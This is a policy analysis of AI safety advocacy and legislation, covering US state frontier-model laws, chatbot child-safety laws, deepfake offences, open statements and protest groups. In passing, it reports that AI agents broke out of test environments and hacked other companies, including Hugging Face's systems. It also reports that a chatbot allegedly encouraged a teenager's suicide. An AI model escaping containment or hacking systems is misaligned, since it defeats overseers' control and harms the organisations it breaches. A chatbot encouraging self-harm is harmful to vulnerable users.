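The sponsors' last task was to persuade Newsom. On 24 September, Encode AI (2025) and 22 other groups sent him a letter that matched the bill's main provisions to passages from his own experts' report. The business groups used the same report against the bill, citing its warning against thresholds based on company size. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September.

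SB 1047 and SB 53 make a better comparison than most pairs of bills because they had the same governor, the same author and two of the same three sponsors. But SB 53 was both narrower and closely tied to a report that the governor had commissioned, so its success doesn't show which of these differences mattered more. The sponsors clearly influenced the text. It is harder to say whether California would have passed a similar law without them, because Newsom had promised to act and Wiener had already shown that he would introduce such a bill.

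### New York rewrites its bill to match California's

New York's legislature passed a stronger bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025. Its author in the Assembly, Alex Bores, originally wanted four things: a safety plan, outside review of the plan, protection for whistleblowers and disclosure of serious incidents. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), legislators removed the outside review and the whistleblower protection before passing the bill. It still prohibited companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it allowed fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

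New York's governor can sign a bill on condition that the legislature then passes agreed changes, called "chapter amendments". Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) describes how Governor Kathy Hochul used this power to propose replacing the original bill's entire text with one almost identical to SB 53. She reportedly threatened a veto if legislators refused. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes a memo in which she objected that the original bill lacked "adequate specificity".

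The compromise used California's text as its base. It dropped the ban on releasing unsafe models and lowered the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. Legislators kept their 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, a fifth of the time California allows. They also secured a new state office, paid for by the large developers, with the power to make further rules. Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 and the amendments in March 2026.

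California's SB 53 gave New York's governor a weaker text to put in place of the legislature's bill, but it may also have saved that bill from a veto. Bores argued that New York's extra duties proved that a state could demand more than California had.

Parents' groups supported the bill throughout the negotiations. The Tech Oversight Project (2025), which campaigns against large technology companies, credits parents with helping to get it signed. A week before the signing, it had worked with ParentsTogether to organise a letter to Hochul from more than 150 New York parents. The timing is weak evidence of influence, particularly since Hochul had already offered to sign a version of her own.

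### Illinois adds outside audits

The definitions and thresholds in Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, closely follow those in the California and New York laws, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains. Unlike those laws, SB 315 also requires an independent auditor to check each large developer's compliance every year from 2028. Developers may satisfy the Illinois law by following an equivalent federal standard, but only if that standard requires audits at least as rigorous.

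*Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) reports that Scott Wisor, policy director of the Secure AI Project, helped shape the bill. OpenAI and Anthropic supported it, but TechNet objected that auditors would have to make subjective judgements without national standards to guide them. The bill passed the House unanimously, and only five senators voted against it.

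Lawmakers estimate that the three states account for about 40 per cent of the American AI market. Since developers usually offer the same models nationwide, the three laws work much like a national standard. If the groups caused this, they had a lot of influence for their size.

### Utah's modest bill fails

Utah's HB 286 should have passed easily. Its author, Doug Fiefia, was a Republican and former Google sales manager, and Republicans control the state. Like SB 53, the bill set thresholds of 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue, and it gave developers 15 days to report incidents. It would also have required companies to publish child-protection plans if their chatbots had at least a million monthly users and children were likely to use them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill capped penalties at $1 million and cleared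 a House committee without a dissenting vote, PYMNTS reports.

On 12 February 2026 the White House sent the Republican leader of Utah's Senate a one-sentence memo. *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs, 2026) calls the proposal "an unfixable bill that goes against the Administration's AI Agenda" and suggests no changes to any clause. Days later, the House majority leader moved to set the bill aside during the floor debate, and it never received a final vote (Utah Public Radio, 2026). The House Speaker told reporters that he understood the federal government's concerns, and that the House would study the bill further and press ahead with a separate one on companion chatbots (News From The States).

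HB 286 failed even though it was as modest as the laws that passed elsewhere. The Trump administration objected to the whole idea, as part of a wider effort to stop states from regulating AI, so Fiefia had little to gain from conceding particular clauses. Nor could drafting help protect him from leaders of his own party who controlled the timetable. Voters do not seem to have punished him for the bill. In June he beat a sitting state senator in a Republican primary with 69.5 per cent of the vote.

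| Bill | Main requirements | Conceded or left out | Supporters and opponents | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (2024) | Safety protocols, shutdown ability, outside audits, no release of unreasonably dangerous models | Smaller models left out | For: Encode, Action Fund. Against: OpenAI, Google, Meta | Vetoed |
| California SB 53 (2025) | Published safety framework, incident reports within 15 days, whistleblower protection | Audits from 2030 dropped; top penalty cut from $10 million to $1 million | For: Anthropic, unions, child-safety groups. Against: business and technology associations | Signed September 2025 |
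| New York RAISE Act (2025) | Similar framework, incident reports within 72 hours, new state office | Ban on unsafe releases dropped; top fines cut from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million | For: parents' groups, Tech Oversight Project. Against: large AI companies, industry investors | Signed December 2025, then amended |
| Illinois SB 315 (2026) | Similar framework, incident reports within 72 hours, annual outside audits | No outside judgement of whether a framework is good enough | For: OpenAI, Anthropic, Secure AI Project. Against: technology associations | Signed July 2026 |
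| Utah HB 286 (2026) | Safety and child-protection plans, incident reports within 15 days | No control over how developers build models | For: unanimous House committee. Against: White House | No final vote |

### Whether the laws require anything new

Critics object that modest bills mostly write down what companies already do, and they have good grounds in the case of SB 53. Encode AI, one of its sponsors, said the bill "codifies voluntary commitments" by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic told legislators that the bill would formalise practices many developers already followed. Sceptics go further and argue that such laws pass only because the industry consents to them.

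Anthropic answered that companies can abandon voluntary practices. It argued that competition gives developers more reason to cut back on safety work and disclosure as models become more powerful, and that a law stops any of them from gaining an advantage by doing so. Under SB 53, the state can fine a large developer that breaks its own published framework. But the penalty is small even for the smallest companies that the framework rule covers, those with $500 million in revenue. For them, a $1 million fine is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue.

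Advocates can also point out that each later state added duties to the California model. New York shortened the reporting deadline and let a regulator write further rules. Illinois legislators imposed the audits that California had dropped ten months earlier. This supports passing a modest law first and strengthening it later, although New York's experience shows that a governor can also use a modest law to weaken a stronger bill.

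The Illinois audits, however, will check only whether a developer has followed its own framework, not whether the framework would keep anyone safe. Wisor told Dougherty that a company could do everything it had promised and still release a risky model. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, adds that some existing frameworks are too vague to audit, because they promise only that the company "may" ask for outside advice.

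It is too early to know whether the added duties will change what companies do. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027, and the first Illinois audits cannot begin until a year later. The lawmakers behind the three state laws already want more. After OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, Senator Scott Wiener, Bores and Daniel Didech, who carried the Illinois bill in the House, called on AI companies to agree to pace the development of more powerful models until safety research catches up. None of the laws requires companies to do this. *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, published by Wiener's office, specifies that outside parties should verify any such agreement.

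## The view that one visible harm and its victims move governments

Utah's modest frontier-model bill failed because the White House opposed it, but the state's House Speaker still planned to pursue a bill on companion chatbots, AI systems that hold long, personal conversations with their users. Single-harm campaigners would have expected that, because they think legislators act when they can picture the harm and meet the people it affected. Few voters can explain how a frontier model might help somebody make a weapon, but anyone can understand that a teenager died after months of confiding in a chatbot, and politicians of either party find it hard to refuse his parents.

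Two lopsided votes fit this view. The US House of Representatives passed a law on sexual deepfakes 409 to 2 in 2025, and California's Senate passed a chatbot law 39 to 0 in 2026. Between those votes, California's governor vetoed a stricter chatbot bill, although supporters of both chatbot measures cited the same deaths. Visible victims may help get a law passed more than they help make it strict.

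### Evidence, families and lawsuits

Campaigners usually begin by producing their own evidence. Common Sense Media's *Kids’ Online Safety and Consumer Groups Urge Senate Passage of AB 1064* (2025) reports that nearly three-quarters of teenagers had used AI companions and over half used them regularly. Smaller groups can run product tests, which cost less than surveys. In 2025, researchers from two child-safety groups, ParentsTogether Action and the Heat Initiative, posed as children on Character.AI, a service on which users talk to invented characters. They recorded 669 harmful interactions in 50 hours, or one about every four and a half minutes. These tests are good evidence of what the service would do with a child's account, but weaker evidence of what most children encountered, because the testers chose the characters and topics.

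Bereaved parents then gave lawmakers individual cases to consider alongside the numbers. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died in Florida in 2024 after becoming attached to a Character.AI chatbot. She backed California's first chatbot law, and Senator Steve Padilla's office published her thanks when it was signed. Matthew and Maria Raine's son Adam, a 16-year-old Californian, died in April 2025. Matthew Raine told Congress that ChatGPT had gone from homework helper to confidant to "suicide coach", according to CBN's *After Teen's Death, California Passes 'Adam's Law' to Regulate AI Chatbots*.

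The families' lawsuits gave campaigners private conversations between children and chatbots, which they could not have gathered themselves. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026), a staff analysis that legislators receive before they vote, reproduces what the Raines' complaint presents as Adam's last exchange with ChatGPT. It also answers a constitutional objection by citing Garcia's case, in which the judge rejected Character.AI's free-speech defence and let the suit go forward. The suit later settled, so no court tested her claims at trial.

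Campaigners also need a narrow remedy that matches the harm. If a chatbot encouraged a boy's suicidal thoughts, they can ask for a rule requiring chatbots to refer suicidal users to a crisis line. Legislators can understand such a rule quickly, and companies find it hard to oppose in public.

### SB 243 becomes law and AB 1064 does not

California's legislature passed two chatbot bills in September 2025. SB 243, by Senator Steve Padilla, required companies to have a protocol against suicidal content and to refer suicidal users to crisis services. For users they knew were minors, companies also had to disclose that the chatbot was AI, repeat this every three hours with a suggestion to take a break, and take reasonable steps against sexually explicit images. Injured users could sue for at least $1,000 per violation. Early versions included outside audits, but legislators removed them after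 companies objected to the cost and to disclosing confidential information, according to a TechNet letter quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

AB 1064, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, was much stricter. Common Sense Media sponsored it, and more than two dozen organisations, including Encode, supported it. An early version, which LegiPlex reproduces, would have made companies submit risk assessments of AI products for children to a state board. By September its backers had narrowed the bill to companion chatbots. This version would have barred companies from offering one to children unless it was "not foreseeably capable" of harmful conduct such as encouraging self-harm or engaging in sexual exchanges, as Tech Policy Press' *Newsom Sides With Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff* explains.

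Newsom signed SB 243 on 13 October and vetoed AB 1064 hours later, Newsday reports. He condemned the conduct that AB 1064 addressed as abhorrent but feared that the bill might "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of chatbots. His concern was reasonable because developers cannot guarantee what a language model will produce, and a cautious company might have decided that no chatbot could meet the bill's test.

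Common Sense Media blamed industry pressure instead, in *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids' AI Safety Legislation* (2025). The Los Angeles Times' *State rejects AI safety laws as firms threaten exit* (2025) reported that TechNet had run social media advertisements urging a veto. Newsom may have had both reasons. Despite the Raine and Setzer cases, he vetoed AB 1064 once he had a milder bill on the same subject to sign. In his veto message, he promised to work with legislators on another bill in 2026.

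### Rival ballot measures and a merger

Californians can enact a law by popular vote, without the legislature or the governor, if its backers collect enough signatures. Common Sense Media filed such a measure on 22 October. MultiState's *California's AI Chatbot Battle Moves to the Ballot Box* notes that the measure reused much of AB 1064's wording. It would also have banned smartphones during the school day.

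OpenAI filed its own measure on 5 December. According to Ballotpedia's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media announce joint California ballot initiative*, the measure covered disclosure, a suicide protocol and reports to the state, all much like SB 243. Under both measures, the one with more votes would win, so a victory for OpenAI's version could have cancelled the stricter one.

On 9 January 2026 the two organisations announced a joint measure, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. OpenAI's Chris Lehane said that Common Sense Media had credibility with voters, lawmakers and parents, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*. James Steyer, who runs Common Sense Media, cited polls showing overwhelming support for stronger protections. CalMatters reported that his organisation gave up the school phone ban and the bar on minors using chatbots capable of erotic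 talk. In return, OpenAI accepted age estimation, yearly outside audits and a ban on advertising targeted at children, none of which SB 243 required.

Other advocates objected to both the text and the way the two organisations had agreed on it. In February Bennett, Haworth and colleagues (2026), who led or represented eight child-safety and technology groups, sent legislators a list of flaws. The official text, Bell, McAndrews & Hiltachk's *Parents & Kids Safe AI Act* (2026), confirms the main ones. It defines "severe harm" as significant physical injury, which excludes emotional damage. Only the Attorney General could have enforced the new duties, and fines for failing to maintain safeguards could not have exceeded $1,000 per violation. Legislators could have amended the law only with a two-thirds vote in both chambers, and only to further its purposes. Families could still have sued under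 other state laws, but only as individuals, and Bennett and colleagues inferred from this that the measure would block class actions.

John Bennett, whose California Initiative for Technology and Democracy had worked on the same side as Common Sense Media, complained that Steyer had negotiated alone with OpenAI. The tactics also puzzled him. He said in LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates* that advocates usually file an extremely strong proposal and bargain down from it in the legislature. In March, EPIC joined a coalition that asked OpenAI to withdraw the measure (EPIC, 2026). OpenAI and Common Sense Media put the effort on hold. OpenAI also funded a child-safety coalition without disclosing it.

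### Adam's Law

The legislature had already resumed work in April, when committees advanced twin bills by Padilla, Bauer-Kahan and Assemblymember Buffy Wicks, according to *Nation’s Strongest Chatbot Protections for Children Advance in California Legislature* (2026), from Wicks's office. One of them, SB 1119, which lawmakers named Adam's Law, passed the Senate 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4 in late August. Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026 at an event where Maria Raine held a photograph of her son and politicians of both parties spoke, the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* reports.

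| | AB 1064 (vetoed 2025) | Merged ballot measure (halted 2026) | SB 1119 (signed 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main rule | No companion chatbots for children unless "not foreseeably capable" of harmful conduct | Yearly risk assessment and proportionate safeguards | Risk assessment before release; reasonable measures against listed conduct |
| Harms covered | Encouraging self-harm, eating disorders, violence or illegal acts; sexual exchanges | Significant physical injury from suicide, self-harm or threats of violence | Physical and financial harm, severe emotional harm, privacy intrusion, discrimination |
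| Limits on children's use | No access unless the chatbot met the test | Parents could set time limits | One hour per session and two hours a day, no notifications, no lasting memory, unless a parent changes them |
| Outside audits | None | Yearly | Every two years, the first by 2029 |
| Enforcement | Civil penalties and lawsuits | Attorney General only; up to $1,000 per violation, or $10,000 if wilful | Public prosecutors; up to $5,000 per child, or $15,000 if intentional. Families can sue over some breaches |

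SB 1119 drops AB 1064's central idea by allowing a company to offer children a chatbot that could misbehave, provided the company has taken reasonable measures to prevent this. That removes most of Newsom's stated objection. But SB 1119 goes further than AB 1064 by regulating how long children talk to a chatbot as well as what the chatbot produces.

Legislators softened the bill over the summer. The July version required companies to tell a parent within 12 hours if a child faced a substantial risk of harm. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), limits this duty to a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, and lets a company offer the child a direct link to a crisis line instead. Audits went from yearly to every two years. The July version also let families seek punitive damages, but the National Law Review does not list these among the final law's remedies.

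Advocates also got some of what they wanted. The Children's Advocacy Institute, a centre at the University of San Diego, opposed the bill in April but by July was offering to support it if legislators strengthened it. The institute and a teachers' union wanted a clear ban on chatbots that simulate intimacy with children. The final law requires companies to prevent chatbots from expressing romantic interest, claiming a special relationship with the child or encouraging emotional reliance.

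The bill's clause on memory pleased both OpenAI and Adam Raine's parents. The Raines welcomed the power to switch off a chatbot's memory of earlier conversations. In a letter supporting the bill, OpenAI (2026) called memory "integral" to a safe product for teenagers and praised legislators for preserving responsible uses of it. The final text lets companies give 16- and 17-year-olds memory by default if they add effective safeguards.

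### What the ballot threat achieved

A chatbot law was likely in 2026 without any ballot measure. Bloomberg Government's *Newsom Faces Pressure Campaign Over AI Chatbots’ Child Safety* (2025) reports that Newsom had promised one before Common Sense Media filed its measure, and that Bauer-Kahan was planning to bring her bill back. Steyer still used the measure as leverage. Axios' *OpenAI and kids' safety advocates team up on California ballot measure* (2026) reports that he said in January that if legislators passed something similar quickly, it "would save us a lot of money".

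The initiative's influence on the bill's text is easier to prove. The Assembly committee's analysis describes SB 1119 as building on the initiative's framework, and some clauses match almost word for word. Both texts, for example, require companies to prevent chatbots from soliciting gifts, purchases or other "expenditures framed as necessary to maintain the relationship". The documents do not show whether Common Sense Media or OpenAI first wrote that line.

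The threat probably also changed OpenAI's public position. Its lobbyists had opposed AB 1064, but after the company agreed to audits and age checks in January, it would have struggled to oppose them in August. In its letter, OpenAI presents SB 1119 as a continuation of the joint measure. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, instead argues in *AI Giants Go on Charm Offensive to Avert Public Backlash* that public fear has made it untenable for AI companies to oppose every rule, so they try to influence the rules.

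The critics of the merger can also claim some influence. SB 1119 covers emotional harm, lets families sue, carries higher fines and can be amended by an ordinary vote. Bennett and colleagues had found the measure lacking on all four points. They gained less on transparency, since full audit reports remain confidential and the public gets only summaries. But Bauer-Kahan, who helped write SB 1119, had already written a tougher bill and might have made the same changes without their criticism.

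Small groups could not easily copy the ballot tactic, because the measure needed 546,651 valid signatures, which usually means paying people to collect them. The small groups did work that cost less, reading the text closely and telling the legislature what was wrong with it.

### AI-made sexual images

Campaigners against AI-made sexual images have used the same method in several countries. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material and gets it taken down, supplied the counts. In one month of 2023, its analysts found 20,254 AI-generated images on one dark-web forum. They examined the 11,108 that seemed most likely to be criminal and judged that 2,978 broke British law. In a similar 30-day exercise in 2024, they found 3,512 criminal images. The charity also confirmed 3,440 AI-made abuse videos in 2025, compared with 13 the year before. These counts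 cannot measure the total, because they depend on where analysts look, but trained staff checked each image against the law.

When Britain's Home Office announced in February 2025 that it would ban AI tools designed to make child abuse images, it quoted the charity's 2024 count. This shows that officials valued the evidence, though they may have wanted the ban already.

Adult survivors had more visible influence over a second British offence, creating a sexual deepfake of an adult. A woman known as Jodie, whose friend had posted such images of her, campaigned with women's groups and the law professor Clare McGlynn. They wanted the offence to depend only on the victim's lack of consent. The government at first wanted prosecutors to have to prove a motive as well, such as sexual gratification or a wish to cause distress. Baroness Owen, a Conservative peer, put the campaigners' approach into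 a private member's bill and then pressed it as an amendment to a government data bill. Ministers gave way, and the offence became law in June 2025. Owen's bill never passed, but it gave peers a ready text to fight for, which is the most that Sobel's superintelligence bill can realistically achieve.

In the United States, Elliston Berry was 14 when a classmate in Texas used an app to turn her photographs into fake nudes. The pictures stayed on Snapchat for about nine months, until Senator Ted Cruz's office intervened. Cruz, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, sponsored the Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025. The Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, including AI-made ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request, which directly addresses Berry's complaint about the delay. Encode counts the Act among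 its successes, but Melania Trump campaigned for it and Meta, Google and Snap supported it, so a small group's contribution is hard to isolate.

A scandal played a larger part in the European ban. The European Commission's November 2025 proposal to amend the EU's AI Act contained no ban on "nudification" apps, which undress people in photographs. Around the new year, people used Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, to produce huge numbers of sexualised images of real women and children. European legislators then added a ban that takes effect on 2 December 2026. In Britain, ministers brought the new deepfake offence into force in February 2026, eight months after Parliament had passed it. Campaigners in both places had already been calling for action, and the scandal made it urgent.

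### Whether vivid cases make bad law

Critics reply that sympathy is a poor basis for drafting laws. ITIF, a Washington think tank that generally favours light regulation, describes a legislative reflex to "protect the children" with every new technology in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026). It argues that age checks and bans cut children off from a technology's benefits without addressing its risks. According to Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025), critics of AB 1064 also claimed that the bill would have made regulators the judges of truth by requiring chatbots to be factually accurate. TechNet objects that SB 1119's time limits cover general assistants as well as companion chatbots, so a 17-year-old could run out of time while doing schoolwork.

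The evidence can also become less accurate as advocates repeat it. Bennett's organisation told the Assembly committee that 20 per cent of students had been in a romantic relationship with AI. That figure probably comes from a Center for Democracy and Technology survey in which 19 per cent of high-school students said they or somebody they knew had been in one. In the committee's own analysis, about half of teenagers use companion chatbots, whereas Common Sense Media's figure is nearly three-quarters. OpenAI disclosed that over a million people a week talk to ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts, but that figure does not measure how many people the product has harmed.

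The critics' best example is the Take It Down Act, because some of the objections to it came from victims' advocates. The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which helps people whose intimate images were shared without their consent, had wanted for years to make such sharing a federal crime. But it opposed the Act's requirement that platforms remove reported images within 48 hours, which has few safeguards against false complaints and could lead platforms to delete lawful material. Trump told Congress that he would use the law himself because, he said, nobody was treated worse online.

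Defenders of the method can point to the changes between AB 1064 and SB 1119. Legislators took a year, heard from companies and replaced the test that worried Newsom. They also replaced a vague ban on "excessively sycophantic" replies with a ban on more specific conduct, as business groups had asked. The Raine case kept the subject on the agenda but did not determine the remedy. This defence holds only if somebody has the time and expertise to improve the first draft.

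### Harms that have no victims yet

Another objection, which matters more to frontier-risk groups, is that governments that wait for victims will neglect dangers that would be irreversible by the time victims appeared. Superintelligence, for example, has no victims yet. Less visible present harms can be neglected too. The EU amendment that banned nudification apps also postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, until at least December 2027.

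Encode has worked on both child safety and frontier AI, supporting AB 1064 and SB 1119 while sponsoring California's frontier-model bills. Its vice president, Adam Billen, argued that the deaths of Adam Raine and Sewell Setzer showed how quickly AI could become more dangerous to children than social media. Work on child safety can also give a group standing with legislators it later approaches about other risks.

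The rules may also carry over to frontier risks. SB 1119 requires risk assessments before release, incident reports and outside audits, all of which frontier-risk groups want for the most capable models. California had removed the audits from SB 53 a year earlier, so concern about a visible harm secured a safeguard that concern about an invisible one had not. But the auditors will check only whether companies protect children, not whether ChatGPT's underlying model could help somebody build a biological weapon.

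## The view that public pressure must come first

Frontier-risk groups seldom have bereaved parents who can testify to a committee. Movement-builders think these groups must create political pressure in other ways, and that briefings and bills will achieve little until they do. An official who privately worries about advanced AI knows that companies can punish action with lobbying and election spending, while inaction usually carries no political penalty. A small group can't do much about the companies, but it may be able to get officials penalized for inaction.

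To get an official to act, a coalition first has to make its concern respectable enough for the official to repeat in public, and then convince the official that voters or journalists will notice if nothing happens. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* quotes researchers at Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest, who think social movements may suit AI particularly well because the technology develops quickly and unpredictably.

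Campaigners have three main tools. An open statement carries the authority of its signatories, so an official who would not cite an unknown campaign group can cite a Nobel laureate who signed it. Publicity, through paid advertisements or news coverage, reaches voters who do not follow AI policy. Protest lets a handful of people get coverage they could not afford to buy, and a blockade also inconveniences a company directly.

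### Three open statements and what followed them

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published a letter asking all AI laboratories to pause training their most advanced systems for at least six months. Dawn reports that more than 30,000 people signed it, including Elon Musk. No leading laboratory paused, and Musk later launched his own AI company, xAI. But politicians did respond. In April a dozen members of the European Parliament working on the EU's AI Act wrote that they disagreed with the letter's more alarmist passages but agreed that powerful AI needed political attention. They asked for an international summit.

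The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement, published that May, called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It proposed no policy, so the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic could sign it together with their critics. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's Prime Minister, said the government was looking at it very carefully. In September Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the European Commission, quoted it in her annual address to the European Parliament.

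The British government also acted, announcing in June 2023 the first global summit on AI safety. At the summit in November, 28 countries and the EU acknowledged that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm, and Britain launched an institute to test the most capable models. Of the three statements, this one most plausibly influenced a government. But Britain had already promised £100 million for a taskforce on such models in April, a month before the statement, and ChatGPT's success had made AI a concern for most governments. The statement has more clearly helped later campaigners, since ControlAI's staff show it to parliamentarians at the start of their briefings.

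On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a far more demanding statement, only 30 words long. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that this can be done safely and controllably, and until the public strongly supports it. According to Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'*, the signatories included the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, signed but said that this was not a ban "in the usual sense", only a request for adequate safety measures. The conditions therefore made the statement easier to sign but left signatories room to disagree about what they had asked for. The institute's next newsletter reported almost 65,000 signatures.

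The idea has since reached legislatures through bills that Sobel and Sanders introduced in September 2026, though neither has become law. That month, world leaders at the United Nations called for restraint in the race to superintelligence. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, Aguirre (2026) welcomed the call on the Institute's behalf but asked for practical solutions. Heads of state also issued a joint statement, "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". In *We must pressure AI companies*, Brakel (2026) responded for the Institute by calling for pressure on the companies to immediately limit recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI.

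Heads of state were using language that had sounded eccentric in 2023. But they spoke after AI agents had broken out of test environments and hacked other companies, and after several leaders of AI companies had asked for more oversight. Either development could explain the change better than a petition from the previous year. No government has adopted the prohibition.

Attention from a powerful official may not change policy either. Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance read *AI 2027*, an essay that imagines a rapid and dangerous race to superintelligence. The Trump administration still tried to stop states from regulating AI.

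### Advertising and a warning to candidates

In February 2026 the Future of Life Institute began an advertising campaign called "Protect What's Human". Hardin (2026), in *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign*, announced that it could spend up to $8 million, starting in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. That is more than three times the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's total spending in 2024, but it is a small sum for five states. Cardinal & Pine (2026) reports that North Carolina's share was $1.2 million for television, streaming and online advertisements. This is about 11 cents for each of the state's 11 million residents.

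Nobody seems to have published a measurement of the campaign's effect. The Institute could have measured it by running the advertisements first in randomly chosen towns, then polling people there and elsewhere. National polls are a poor substitute, but they show no sign of a jump in concern. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports a figure of 63 per cent from a survey in the month of the launch. In October, 64 per cent told AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago, that AI was developing too fast. The polls are not strictly comparable, because 16 per cent of Pew's respondents were unsure, while almost everybody in the AP-NORC poll chose an answer.

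Campaigners also have to decide which concern to emphasize. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety, found that the public ranks existential risk lowest among its concerns about AI, below job losses and damage to human relationships, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The Institute's advertisements were about relationships, values and work. These subjects probably reach more people than a warning about extinction would, but voters who are worried about their jobs may demand retraining or unemployment benefits, which would not make frontier models safer.

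Guardrails Action, an advocacy group, tried a more direct threat shortly before the midterm elections. *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates* (Gold, 2026) reports that the group sent politicians a letter warning of "active, mobilized opposition" if they did not commit to safety regulation. There is no public evidence that the letter changed a candidate's position. On the same day as the letter, Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that also wants stronger rules, announced $1.2 million of advertising against three industry-backed candidates. *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates* (Curi, 2026) reports that Leading the Future, the industry super PAC backing them, had raised more than $140 million.

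Some candidates feared the industry more. In September, Politico reported that Democratic advisers were privately telling candidates in close races to avoid talking about AI regulation, in case technology groups spent heavily against them. Common Dreams' *'F\*ck the Consultants'* quotes a Sanders aide and a campaign-finance specialist who thought this was bad advice because regulation is popular. They may be right about the voters, but this view depends on what candidates fear, and the industry had done more to frighten them.

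Likely presidential candidates behaved differently that month. Governor Gavin Newsom signed an executive order to speed up a California law on independent oversight and shutdown switches. Governor Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania called for federal rules that "prioritize safety above all else". Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act, said the issue's salience had "climbed dramatically", according to Boston 25 News' *Potential Democratic candidates race to respond to AI threat amid Trump's dismissals*. These politicians sensed that voters wanted action, as the movement-builders' theory predicts. But they were reacting to a series of AI hacks and warnings from AI companies' own leaders, neither of which a small group had arranged.

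### PauseAI and Stop AI

Two groups have tried to create this pressure through street protests. Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in 2023. The group wants an international treaty to halt the training of the most powerful AI systems until developers can show that those systems are safe. Its volunteers write to legislators and hold lawful demonstrations, and avoid disruptive civil disobedience. In mid-2025, they staged a mock trial of Google DeepMind outside the company's London office.

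Stop AI, which started in the San Francisco Bay Area in 2024, wants a permanent ban on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most things a person can. Its members practise non-violent civil disobedience and have blocked the entrances to OpenAI's offices, knowing that the police would arrest them. In November 2025, an investigator for the lawyers defending some of them served a subpoena on Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, while he was on stage at a public event. The incident got wide news coverage.

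Later that month, OpenAI told staff in San Francisco to stay inside after a reported threat from a man previously associated with Stop AI. The group said it remained committed to non-violence. Critics of disruptive protest worry that a legislator who hears about such a threat may become less willing to meet anyone who campaigns on AI risk.

### Whether radical protest discredits moderates

Disruptive activists usually make themselves less popular. In six experiments on movements including animal rights and opposition to abortion, Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff found that people identified less with a movement after reading about its extreme protests, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business. But a movement's moderates might still gain support if they look reasonable by comparison. Researchers call any increase or decrease in support for moderates caused by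 radicals a radical flank effect.

Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) tested this possibility in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, using two online experiments with 2,772 people in total, one on animal rights and one on climate change. Each participant first read about an activist group whose aims and tactics the researchers varied separately. In the climate experiment, the group wanted either to phase out fossil fuels over 15 years or to end their use within one, and its members either marched peacefully or damaged company property and threw stones at employees' cars. All participants then read the same description of a second, moderate group and rated their support for it.

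When the first group used radical tactics, average support for the moderates rose from 5.01 to 5.25 in the animal rights experiment and from 69.3 to 73.2 in the climate experiment, which used a different scale. Both gains are about 0.14 standard deviations. At that size, about 54 per cent of the time a random person who had read about the radical tactics would support the moderates more than a random person who had not. If the tactics had no effect, the figure would be 50 per cent. The radicals lost much more support than the moderates gained. In the animal rights experiment, support for the radicals fell from 3.94 to 2.99, four times the moderates' gain.

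Radical aims reduced support even more for the group that held them, from 4.46 to 2.53 in the animal rights experiment, and did not significantly raise support for the moderates. These experiments therefore give little support to some AI campaigners' hope that a demand to ban superintelligence will make disclosure laws look mild, at least among the general public. A legislator choosing between two actual bills might respond differently.

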